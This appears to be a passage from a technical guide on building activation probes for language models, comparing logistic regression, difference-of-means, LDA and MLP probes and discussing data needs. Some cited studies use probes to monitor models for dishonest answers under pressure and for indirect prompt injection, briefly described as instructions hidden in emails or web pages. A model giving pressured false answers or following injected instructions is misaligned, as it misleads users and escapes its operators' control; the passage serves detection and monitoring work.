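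Lee and colleagues tested this directly by fitting logistic regression to hidden states from three models and three datasets of factual and hallucinated answers. The average AUROC was 0.928 without a penalty and 0.952 with a strong one. When they rescaled the data so that every direction had the same variance and refitted the penalised probe, its AUROC fell to 0.790. With equal variances, the penalty no longer distinguishes directions that carry structure from those that are mostly noise.

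Much of the useful information seems to lie in the high-variance directions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes on trivia questions to judge whether a model's own answers were correct. They projected Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional hidden states onto the highest-variance directions of the training data. With only 64 directions, the probe kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on trivia questions and 95% on a second dataset. On a third dataset, about obscure people and things, it kept only 56%, and matching the full probe took 256 directions. These were MLP probes, but a linear probe cannot use discarded directions either.

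The builder can also fit logistic regression on the principal components of the hidden states, keeping only the k directions of largest variance. This shrinks the problem and can make fitting faster, but the selection ignores the labels, so it can discard a low-variance direction that separates the classes well. Lee and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.795 and 0.929 for a related method that selects directions by variance, and penalised logistic regression on all coordinates beat both. Principal components make most sense when the full vectors are too large to store or fit comfortably.

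### Difference of means and discriminant analysis

The simplest alternative needs no optimisation. The difference-of-means probe uses

w = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states of positive and negative texts. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this direction with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the coordinates vary, and vary together, within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

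In a simplified example, eight messages to the clinic each have a hidden state of two numbers. Both numbers rise and fall together with something unrelated to urgency, such as message length, and urgency adds 5 to the first number only.

| Message | Hidden state | Difference-of-means score | LDA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine 1 | (5, 5) | 25 | 1 |
| Routine 2 | (−5, −5) | −25 | −1 |
| Routine 3 | (1, −1) | 5 | 5 |
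| Routine 4 | (−1, 1) | −5 | −5 |
| Urgent 1 | (10, 5) | 50 | 14 |
| Urgent 2 | (0, −5) | 0 | 12 |
| Urgent 3 | (6, −1) | 30 | 18 |
| Urgent 4 | (4, 1) | 20 | 8 |

The routine messages average (0, 0) and the urgent ones (5, 0), so the difference of means is w = (5, 0) and each message's score is five times its first number. A cut-off of 12.5, halfway between the two classes' mean scores, flags the first routine message and misses the second urgent one. The AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

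For LDA, the variance of each coordinate within a class is (25 + 25 + 1 + 1)/4 = 13, and the covariance between them is (25 + 25 − 1 − 1)/4 = 12. The determinant is 13² − 12² = 25, which gives

w = (1/25) · (13 · 5, −12 · 5) = (2.6, −2.4)

With the halfway cut-off, now 6.5, LDA classifies all eight messages correctly. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so the difference of means gives it a weight of zero, but LDA uses it to subtract the part of the first coordinate that is due to length. Standardising would not have helped the difference of means, because it rescales each coordinate separately and leaves the second weight at zero. The first principal component does worse than either method, with an AUROC of 0.69, because it mostly follows length. The direction found by logistic regression moves from (1, 0) under a very strong penalty to (3, −2) as the penalty shrinks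 to zero.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score ranks texts better than LDA with the true means and covariance. In practice, the builder has to estimate the covariance matrix, which has more than six million distinct entries for 3,584 coordinates. Bhandari and colleagues use random matrix theory to show how inaccurate the estimates can be. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, 20,000 texts with 3,072 coordinates give estimates that range from 0.37 to 1.94. LDA inverts the matrix, so it multiplies the weight of the direction with the lowest estimate by 2.7 instead of 1, only because that variance was underestimated by chance. With fewer texts than coordinates, some estimates are exactly zero and the matrix has no inverse.

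The remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix. One can add a constant λ to every variance, or use the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which sets the amount of mixing based on the noise in the data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares these options in a detector of adversarial prompts, using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are actually positive. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 was 61.3 without shrinkage, 86.0 with an added constant and 86.3 with Ledoit–Wolf. In the test with scarce data, F1 was 81.7 with the added constant and 79.6 with Ledoit–Wolf.

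Some software shrinks each class's covariance separately and then combines the results. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) reports that this fails with two examples per class, and instead pools the classes before shrinking.

The difference of means is a sensible choice when there are too few texts to estimate more than two averages, or as a quick check on a more elaborate probe. LDA with shrinkage suits larger training sets in which texts in both classes vary in ways unrelated to the label, and it has no iterative fitting to tune. Logistic regression doesn't share LDA's assumption that the classes are Gaussian, and *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) notes that it can be more flexible when that assumption is wrong. Lee and colleagues found that neither class was Gaussian in any of their nine combinations of model and dataset.

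### How the methods compare in practice

Several recent studies fitted more than one of these probes to the same hidden states. One of them, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B would obey the developer or the user when their instructions conflicted. The table gives results on text from the same source as the training data. All results are AUROC except those from *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

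| Study | Difference of means | LDA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, hallucinated answers | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, truthfulness and sentiment | 0.60–0.89 | 0.96–0.98 | not tested |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues, conflicting instructions | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, correct answers | 0.54–0.66 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.62–0.73 |
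| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, three behaviours, mean pooling | 0.93–1.00 | not tested | 0.97–1.00 |

The difference of means does worse than the other probes on text like the training text, sometimes by a lot. In the study of conflicting instructions, a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 0.80, so the difference of means added almost nothing. Bhandari and colleagues applied the difference of means to raw hidden states and logistic regression to standardised ones, which may explain part of the gap between them. Neither LDA nor logistic regression is consistently better than the other.

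In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the best results came when the constant added to each variance was about equal to the average variance within a class, which is a convenient starting value for LDA. Bhandari and colleagues had between 643,000 and 1.22 million training examples, and shrinkage changed their test AUROC by at most 0.01. For two of their models, fitting LDA on the full data instead of 20,000 examples raised AUROC by 0.03 and 0.05.

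Lee and colleagues also found that AUROC fell to 0.499 when they removed the difference-of-means direction from the data. They take this as evidence that the signal is mostly a shift in the mean. But any linear probe would fail after this removal, because it makes the class means equal. A linear score can differ on average between two classes only if their means differ, and when the means are equal, the best logistic regression weights are zero. The AUROC of 0.83 for the mean difference alone is better evidence of how much that direction captures.

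Probes that perform similarly can also point in very different directions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.30 between LDA and logistic regression, and 0.02 between LDA and the difference of means. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to where a model represents a property.

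On text from new sources, the difference of means often catches up with other linear probes. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, logistic regression beat it in three of four new-source comparisons with mean pooling but in none of the four with last-token hidden states. On one set of deceptive and honest answers, the last-token AUROC was 0.96 for the difference of means and 0.82 for logistic regression. The study chose its layers with difference-of-means probes, which gives them a slight advantage. Bhandari and colleagues found a similar reversal in one of their three models, Qwen2.5-3B, where the difference of means scored 0.67 on both new datasets and the other linear probes scored 0.59 to 0.64. In the other two models, the difference of means still scored below LDA.

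Mishra and colleagues trained probes on textbook-style medical statements and tested them on the same kind of material rewritten as terse clinical notes. On the notes, the difference of means beat logistic regression by an average of 0.07 AUROC. They suggest that the L2 penalty tied the logistic regression probe too closely to textbook style. It is at least as plausible that the penalty, set at C = 1, was too weak for 800 texts, since a stronger penalty pushes logistic regression towards the difference of means. Trying smaller values of C, which strengthen the penalty, would distinguish the two explanations.

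### A default recipe

1. Split off the test texts first, and keep paraphrases, matched pairs and parts of one conversation on the same side.
2. Standardise each coordinate with the means and standard deviations of the training texts.
3. Fit logistic regression with an L2 penalty, trying C from 0.0001 to 10 in steps of ten, and choose by five-fold cross-validation. If several values do about equally well, take the smallest.
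4. Refit on all training texts and score the test set once.
5. Fit a difference-of-means probe on the same data and compare the two on text from a new source.

Published values of C vary widely, and many studies keep the default of 1 from the Python library scikit-learn. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) uses this default for its main results, to simulate having too few positive texts to set any aside for tuning.

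| Study | Standardised? | Penalty | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | yes | C = 0.001 | averages probes from the five best layers |
| Tsatsos | yes | C = 1 | mean of the last 8 tokens |
| Bhandari and colleagues | yes | C = 1 | up to 2,000 iterations |
| Mishra and colleagues | not stated | C = 1 | last token of the question |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | yes | λ = 10, usually equivalent to C = 0.1 | no constant b |
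| Tyagi and Heimersheim | not stated | C = 1, with a separate sweep from 0.001 to 10,000 | extra weight for the rarer class |

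## When a small neural network does better than a linear probe

Some labels depend on combinations of features that a weighted sum can't capture. An MLP probe can learn these combinations, but it can also fit chance patterns in the training texts. In published comparisons, MLP probes were up to six percentage points more accurate than linear probes on one task and did clearly worse on others.

### The MLP probe

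An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

p = sigmoid(v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b)

Each of the m rows of the matrix W is a list of weights, like those of a linear probe. Multiplying W by the hidden state h gives m weighted sums, and c adds a constant to each. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The m results are the probe's hidden units. A second list of weights, v, combines them, and b is a final constant. Without ReLU, the formula would reduce to a weighted sum of the coordinates of h plus a constant, which is a linear probe.

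For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters. An MLP probe with 128 hidden units has 128 × 4,096 in W, 128 in c, 128 in v and one in b, or 524,545 in total. If it takes the hidden states from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B as input, it has about 16.8 million.

Running an MLP probe still adds little compute, since its half a million multiplications per token are less than 0.01% of what an 8-billion-parameter model does anyway. But it is harder to train than logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which has a single best solution that any sound fitting method will find. The MLP's result depends on the seed, the learning rate and when training stops.

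### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose the clinic wants to find patients who are getting worse. Let x₁ be 1 if the message contains "worse" and 0 if it contains "better", and let x₂ be 1 if it contains "not" and 0 otherwise.

| Message | x₁ | x₂ | Deteriorating? | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | MLP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's getting better | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It's getting worse | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
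| It's not getting better | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It's not getting worse | 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of x₁ and x₂, which is true when exactly one of them is true. No linear probe on x₁ and x₂ can separate the classes. It would have to score both deteriorating messages above zero, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It would also have to score the other two below zero, so b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which contradicts the first sum.

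An MLP needs only two hidden units:

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A polynomial probe solves the problem by multiplying inputs instead, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the same four scores. In a real hidden state, nobody knows in advance which products matter, and 4,096 coordinates have about 8.4 million distinct ones, counting squares. A cheaper version multiplies weighted sums:

score = w·h + b + (u₁·h)(t₁·h) + (u₂·h)(t₂·h) + …

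Each extra term adds 8,192 weights. The builder can fit the linear part first, add terms one at a time, and stop when the score on held-out texts no longer improves.

An exclusive-or also explains a well-known failure of linear probes. Researchers trained a language model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then tried to read the state of the board from its hidden states. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that linear probes had high error rates, while MLP probes got the error down to 1.7%. Linear probes later succeeded when researchers labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A piece is black if either it belongs to the opponent or it is black's turn, but not both. With the new labels, the probe no longer had to compute this exclusive-or, so it didn't need a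 hidden layer.

### Combinations that a linear probe can read anyway

A linear probe can read an exclusive-or if the language model has already computed something close to it. Suppose one direction in the hidden state tracks whether x₁ and x₂ are both true. Then the probe can compute the exclusive-or as the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2·(x₁ and x₂).

Language models often seem to contain such directions, even for combinations with no obvious use. Samuel Marks tested this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. He took about 3,000 statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", added "Alice:" to the start of half and "Bob:" to the start of the rest, and saved the hidden state of the final full stop at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. One label was the exclusive-or of "starts with Alice" and "contains not". Linear probes predicted it, and every other exclusive-or Marks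 tried, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements.

A probe for the exclusive-or of two features can get 75% just by checking whether at least one of them is present. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, linear probes could still detect each feature but got no more than 75% on the exclusive-or, so detecting it depended on what the model had learnt in training. Linear probes may not always beat 75% on trained models. One commenter tried a different model on 100,000 product reviews and also got no more than 75%, but had low confidence in the result.

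Marks argued that these extra directions should make linear probes fail on new kinds of text. For example, the clinic might train an urgency probe only on messages about adults. In those messages, "urgent" and "either urgent or about a child, but not both" are the same label, so the probe uses both directions. In messages about children, the two labels are opposites, so the second direction would push the probe toward the wrong answer.

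The table shows this calculation with true coded as +1 and false as −1. The calculation assumes that the three features lie along perpendicular directions and that the clinic uses a difference-of-means probe. The last column shows the results when the hidden states vary only half as much along the exclusive-or direction as along the others.

| Message | Urgent | About a child | Exactly one | Score, equal variation | Score, exclusive-or half as strong |
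|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, urgent | +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Adult, routine | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.25 |
| Child, urgent | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Child, routine | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −0.75 |

With equal variation, the probe is useless on messages about children, even though nothing in the training data looks like a spurious correlation. To avoid this, the clinic would have to vary every feature the language model represents, which is impossible. But linear probes often work on somewhat different text, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

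Shah replied that simple features vary more than their combinations. This helps because, as the last column shows, every message about a child is still on the correct side of zero, though with a smaller margin. Marks's data fit this explanation. "Contains not" and "starts with Alice" showed up in the first and third principal components of the hidden states, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth component onwards. Marks agreed that this reduces the problem but objected that the smaller margin still leaves less room for noise.

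It is less clear why the combinations exist. Shah suggested that some are useful for predicting text and that others are by-products of the model's computation. Another commenter suggested that by-products could arise because the model may compute feature a slightly differently when feature b is present, and a probe can detect any systematic difference. Both accounts could also explain why hidden states don't fill up with combinations of three or more features, whose number doubles with each new feature. These larger combinations would be less useful and less likely to arise by accident.

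A toy network shows how such by-products can arise. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute, for every pair among 100 inputs, whether both were on. Each neuron ended up giving every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, there are therefore four kinds of neuron, one for each combination of weights. A weighted sum of the four can produce any logical function of the pair, including the exclusive-or, which the network was never trained to compute. With the typical weights and one neuron of each kind, the smallest sum of squared probe weights that can read the exclusive-or is about four times as large as the smallest that can read one input alone. An L2 penalty therefore pushes a probe towards the simpler feature when both fit the training labels.

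Probes are still less reliable on negated sentences. Marks found that a probe for true statements transferred well from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements but much less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. Shah pointed out that combining other features with "not" is useful to a model because negation reverses meaning, so the model may represent these combinations more strongly than most. Training data can't cover every variation, but it can at least include negated sentences in both classes.

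### Features that need more than one direction

Language models represent some features in more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around one circle and the months of the year around another. When the researchers moved hidden states along the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday changed as expected.

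The team's definition of such features excludes any feature with several dimensions that can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be two such independent parts. A circle doesn't split this way because each coordinate limits the other. For example, a point at its far right must be at middle height.

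A linear probe can still read the circle, which Engels and colleagues note lies in a small linear subspace. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a probe pointing at Monday gives Monday a score of 1, its neighbours 0.62 and all other days less than zero. A probe for the weekend works too, since Saturday and Sunday are next to each other. But if the clinic takes blood samples on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, no straight line separates those days from the rest, and a probe given only the circle would need a hidden layer. Real hidden states have thousands of other directions, some of which may identify individual days, so a linear probe might still separate them.

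### Where MLP probes did better

The clearest gains for MLP probes come from a study of mathematical reasoning, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026). Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues split the written reasoning of five models into steps and trained probes to predict whether a step is important or removable. They labeled the steps by deleting steps and checking whether the model still reached the right answer. Both classes were equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

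Every probe used hidden states averaged over a step's tokens. Some probes also averaged them over the layers, while others concatenated the layers. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the five models. The MLPs had 128 hidden units. HARP and MATH-500 are collections of maths problems.

| Probe | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, layers averaged | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| MLP, layers averaged | 80.0 | 81.7 |
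| Linear, all layers | 78.4 | 81.4 |
| MLP, all layers | 81.4 | 82.2 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe improved its score by about 4 points when the input was the average over the language model's layers. When the input included all the layers separately, the gain was 3 points on HARP and less than 1 on MATH-500. Averaging mixes up information that a linear probe could have used from separate layers, and some of the hidden layer's apparent advantage comes from making up for that loss. On MATH-500, giving the linear probe all the layers helped almost as much as adding a hidden layer.

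The MLP's advantage over a linear probe also seems to depend on the amount of data. After filtering, HARP supplied between 726 and 2,430 problems per model, each with dozens of steps, while MATH-500 supplied between 114 and 235. On HARP, the all-layer MLP beat the all-layer linear probe for all five models, by 2 to 5 points. On MATH-500, it won for three models, tied for one and lost by 2 points for another. MATH-500 scores typically varied by 1 to 4 points between the three seeds, so most of these differences could be chance. Larger networks brought little improvement. On HARP, going from 128 to 4,096 hidden units changed accuracy by less than one point. On MATH-500, deepening the layer-averaged MLP from two layers to five lowered its score by 5 points for one model and 7 for another.

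Two details of the method may exaggerate the MLPs' advantage over linear probes. Nikankin and colleagues reported each probe's best accuracy on the evaluation data over 30 rounds of training, which favours probes whose accuracy fluctuates more. They also used the same weak penalty for all probes. A linear probe that reads every layer at once has over a hundred thousand weights in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, so it might have done better with a stronger penalty.

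### Where they did worse

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Each probe had 600 training examples, with hidden states reduced to 128 principal components. Kale compared the probes by expected calibration error, which groups similar predictions and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the share of correct answers. If a probe gives a group of answers an average probability of 0.8 and 60% are correct, the gap is 0.2. The table shows the results for hidden states taken after the model had answered, averaged over five models.

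| Probe | Factual questions | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| One-layer MLP | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Two-layer MLP | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

The MLPs' calibration errors were two to four times as large. Kale attributes this to overfitting, which is plausible because an MLP that has memorised 600 examples will also give scores close to 0 or 1 on new ones. A probe that gave only scores of exactly 0 or 1 would have a calibration error equal to its error rate, so values above 0.4 would be expected from a probe that is always certain and wrong more than 40% of the time. But Kale doesn't report AUROC for this comparison, and a probe with exaggerated probabilities can still rank answers well. Kale also did not tune each type of probe separately, so the MLPs might have done better with early stopping or a stronger penalty.

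More training data doesn't always favour the MLP. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. The training sets contained tens of thousands of labelled points, but from only eight combinations of task area, attack type and instructions to the agent. All three were new in the 16 test combinations.

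The team compared three types of probe at four layers. The linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.964 and ranged from 0.948 to 0.972. The MLP's ranged from 0.892 to 0.947, so its best score was just below the linear probe's worst. A residual MLP, which adds shortcut connections around its layers, averaged 0.897 and fell to 0.810 at one layer. Giving the linear probe three neighbouring layers instead of one lowered its average to 0.956, although extra layers had helped in the reasoning study.

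The type of test may explain much of why these results differ. Nikankin and colleagues drew training and evaluation steps from the same collection of problems, so a probe could use any regularity in that collection. Dong and colleagues tested on unfamiliar attacks and tasks, where regularities specific to the eight training combinations no longer help. An MLP can learn more of those regularities than a linear probe. Neither study compared the two types of probe on both kinds of test, so this remains a guess. Tuning is another possible cause, because Dong and colleagues searched over learning rates only for the linear probe and trained all three types with settings that suited it.

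For some labels, linear probes are already so accurate that adding a hidden layer makes little difference. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states of 25 models to predict the grammatical form of a word, such as past tense or plural. Linear classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate at every layer in most of the languages tested, and MLPs with 64 hidden units did about the same. They also trained classifiers to predict each word's dictionary form, but their results conflict on whether MLPs help with that task.

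### How to test whether a hidden layer is worth having

These comparisons suggest starting with a linear probe and making the MLP earn its place:

1. Tune the linear probe's penalty and try several layers, separately and together. Otherwise the MLP may only be making up for a poor linear probe.
2. Train an MLP with 16 to 128 hidden units on the same hidden states. Choose its learning rate, penalty and stopping point on validation texts taken from the training data.
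3. Repeat both on at least five random splits, with a new seed each time, and compare the two probes split by split.
4. Score both on texts from a new source.
5. Read the texts that only the MLP gets right.

Comparing the probes split by split matters because some splits are harder for both. Suppose the clinic's linear probe has AUROCs of 0.90, 0.92, 0.89, 0.91 and 0.93 on five splits, and the MLP has 0.92, 0.93, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94. The ranges overlap, but the MLP scores higher on every split, by 0.016 on average, so the gain is probably real for this kind of message. If the MLP then scores 0.03 lower than the linear probe on messages from another clinic, the linear probe is the safer choice for any service whose messages will change.

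The last step can make the MLP unnecessary. If most of the texts that only the MLP classifies correctly contain negations, the clinic can add more negated messages to the training data or try another layer, then refit the linear probe. If the label mixes two questions, as the Othello label mixed colour and turn, the clinic can train a linear probe for each and combine their answers with a simple rule. If the MLP still does better after this, it may be worth keeping as a filter. Its success is weaker evidence about the language model, though, because a flexible probe may have learnt to work out the label itself.

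## How many labelled examples a probe needs

A few hundred labelled texts are often enough for a good linear probe. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model needs to call an outside tool. Across six models, the probes' mean AUROC was 0.85 with 90 training examples, 0.92 with 450 and 0.94 with 900. Doubling the examples from 450 to 900 added less than 0.02.

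That doesn't settle the matter for a label with very few positives, or for one that covers several quite different kinds of text.

### A handful of positives and many negatives

A clinic might have thousands of routine messages and only three from patients with sepsis. It could train a probe on three messages of each class, or on the three sepsis messages and all the routine ones.

Tyagi and Heimersheim compared these two options because they expect AI developers to face the same problem, with many records of normal behaviour and few of deception. Their first task was to detect spam in emails from the Enron collection, using hidden states from Gemma-2-9B. Their second was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that asks a model a neutral question and then pressures it to answer falsely, for example by claiming that the user's boss insists on the wrong date for the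 Eiffel Tower.

They trained 13 types of probe on 1 to 150 positive examples. The unbalanced training sets had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty, and the balanced ones had as many negatives as positives. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results of the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
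|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages (trained on emails) | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on same-source tests when there were up to ten positives, but made almost no difference when there were 50 or more.

A difference-of-means probe shows why extra negatives help less as the number of positives grows. If a coordinate has variance 1 within each class, the estimated difference between the class means has variance 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With three of each, this is 0.67. With 3 positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 0.33, about the same as with six of each. With 100 positives, increasing the negatives from 100 to 1,750 also nearly halves the variance, but it was already small and falls only from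 0.02 to 0.011.

On text messages, a new source, the extra emails had mixed effects when there were few positive examples and slightly hurt performance when there were many. One possible reason is that 1,750 ordinary Enron emails teach the probe a lot about what is normal at Enron, which helps little with text messages.

Both tasks were also easier than they sound, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked, and only questions that Llama had answered correctly before the pressure began. They did this to judge the probes on what the model knew, but a filter in real use also receives texts that its language model gets wrong.

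Probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples. In the Qwen3 family, this trend was clearest with one to ten positives, but it was uneven. On text messages, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better than the 4-billion-parameter model. Each model was probed at a single layer, so the choice of layer may explain some of this. The tool-calling probes only partly support the trend. With 90 examples, the smallest Qwen3 model scored lowest, but Llama-3.3-70B did no better than Llama-3.1-8B.

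### Class weights

With 3 positives and 1,750 negatives, a probe can get a low training loss by giving every text a low score. Class weights counter this by making each error on the rare class count for more. The "balanced" setting of scikit-learn's *sklearn.utils.class_weight.compute_class_weight* gives every text in a class the weight

number of texts / (number of classes × number of texts in that class)

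Each of the three positives gets a weight of 1,753 / (2 × 3) ≈ 292, and each of the 1,750 negatives gets 1,753 / (2 × 1,750) ≈ 0.5, so both classes have the same total weight, 876.5. A single mislabelled positive carries a third of the positive class's weight, so it is worth having two people check each positive.

The example weights also weaken the L2 penalty, just as a larger training set does. They add up to 1,753 in the unbalanced set and 6 in a balanced set of three and three, so at the same C, the penalty on large coefficients is about 292 times weaker relative to the data in the unbalanced set. When comparing the two kinds of training set, it is better to choose C separately for each, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did in an additional analysis. The choice may not have to be precise, since every C from 0.1 down to 0.0001 worked about equally well for the tool-calling probes.

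Balanced weights also change what p means, because the probe behaves as if half of all messages were positive. If the true share is 3 in 1,753, a message with a p of 0.9 has only about a 1.5% chance of being positive (odds of 9 × 3/1,750), even if the scores are otherwise accurate.

The alternative to reweighting the loss is to discard negatives until the classes match, which makes sense only when positives are plentiful. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses probes to pick training tasks of suitable difficulty for a model. For mathematics, with at least 1,313 positives per model, it cut the training sets to equal numbers of positives and negatives. For software engineering, with only 362 positives, it kept all 1,395 negatives and reweighted the loss. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried sampling the rare texts more often during training, but weighting the loss worked better.

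The negatives don't all need labels. *FunnelAL* (2026), a method for finding examples of a rare class, adds at least 2,000 random unlabelled texts to the training set when that many are available, treats them as negative, and balances the class weights. Its classifier reads text embeddings, but a probe could be trained the same way. If one message in 500 is urgent, 2,000 random messages will include about four urgent ones wrongly labelled as negative. These errors do far less damage than one wrong label in a set of three positives.

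### Positives written by a language model

Tyagi and Heimersheim also gave GPT-4o mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked it to write new ones that differed in structure as well as keywords. A factor of 2x means that there were twice as many positives in total, real and synthetic, as real ones.

For the five best probes, 2x was the best factor. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails would have. Averaged over all 13 types of probe, 3x was best. Performance generally got worse at 10x and 20x, especially when there were very few real emails to start from.

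The types of probe reacted differently:

- Linear probes improved moderately, and the benefit tapered off at the highest factors.
- Cosine similarity probes, which check whether a text's hidden state is closer in direction to the average positive or the average negative, got much worse with more synthetic emails. Near-copies can drag the average positive to the wrong place.
- SAE probes kept improving even at 10x and 20x. They read the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Here each probe used the 1,024 features that differed most between the classes.

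Attention probes had a lower AUROC than other probes when trained on unbalanced data, but they often reached high recall when trained on balanced data.

Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that probes overfit to the style of the generated emails, some of which were very similar to each other. The training set makes this likely. When three real positive emails are expanded by a factor of 20, GPT-4o mini writes 57 of the 60 positives, while every negative is a real email. A probe that detects GPT-4o mini's style therefore gets nearly all of its training labels right. A builder can remove this shortcut by having GPT-4o mini write negatives too.

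### Learning curves for three labels

A builder can also generate the entire training set. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how many generated conversations a probe trained this way needs for three labels: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply is harmful to a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction.

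Checkervarty trained linear probes on 10 to 590 conversations of both classes, written by four language models, and tested the probes on 14 test sets totalling 6,462 conversations. A general prompt gave the models only a definition of the label and an example, while a detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Most of the harmfulness tests and all of the instruction tests paired a good and a bad reply to the same request, so a probe could not succeed on them by recognising the topic.

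The table shows AUROC for probes on Gemma-3-27B. The generated rows use the detailed prompt and are averaged over the four writers. The real rows use conversations from the same sources as the test sets, and fewer of these were available for two of the labels.

| Label and training texts | 10 | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, generated | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
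| High-stakes, real | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Harmful, generated | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Harmful, real | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Instruction, generated | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Instruction, real | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.93 | – | – |

The first two labels are close to their final level after 80 generated conversations, while the instruction probes are still improving at 590. To compare such curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

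A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k is its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples that brings half of the total gain. Its median was 22 for high-stakes, 22 for harmful and 164 for instruction.

A probe needs more training examples than the half-gain size, m, to get most of the gain. If k = 1 and the AUROC rises from 0.5 towards 0.9, it reaches only 0.7 with m examples. Reaching 0.86, which is 90% of the gain, takes 9m examples, or 198 if m is 22 and 1,476 if m is 164. With k = 2, it takes 3m.

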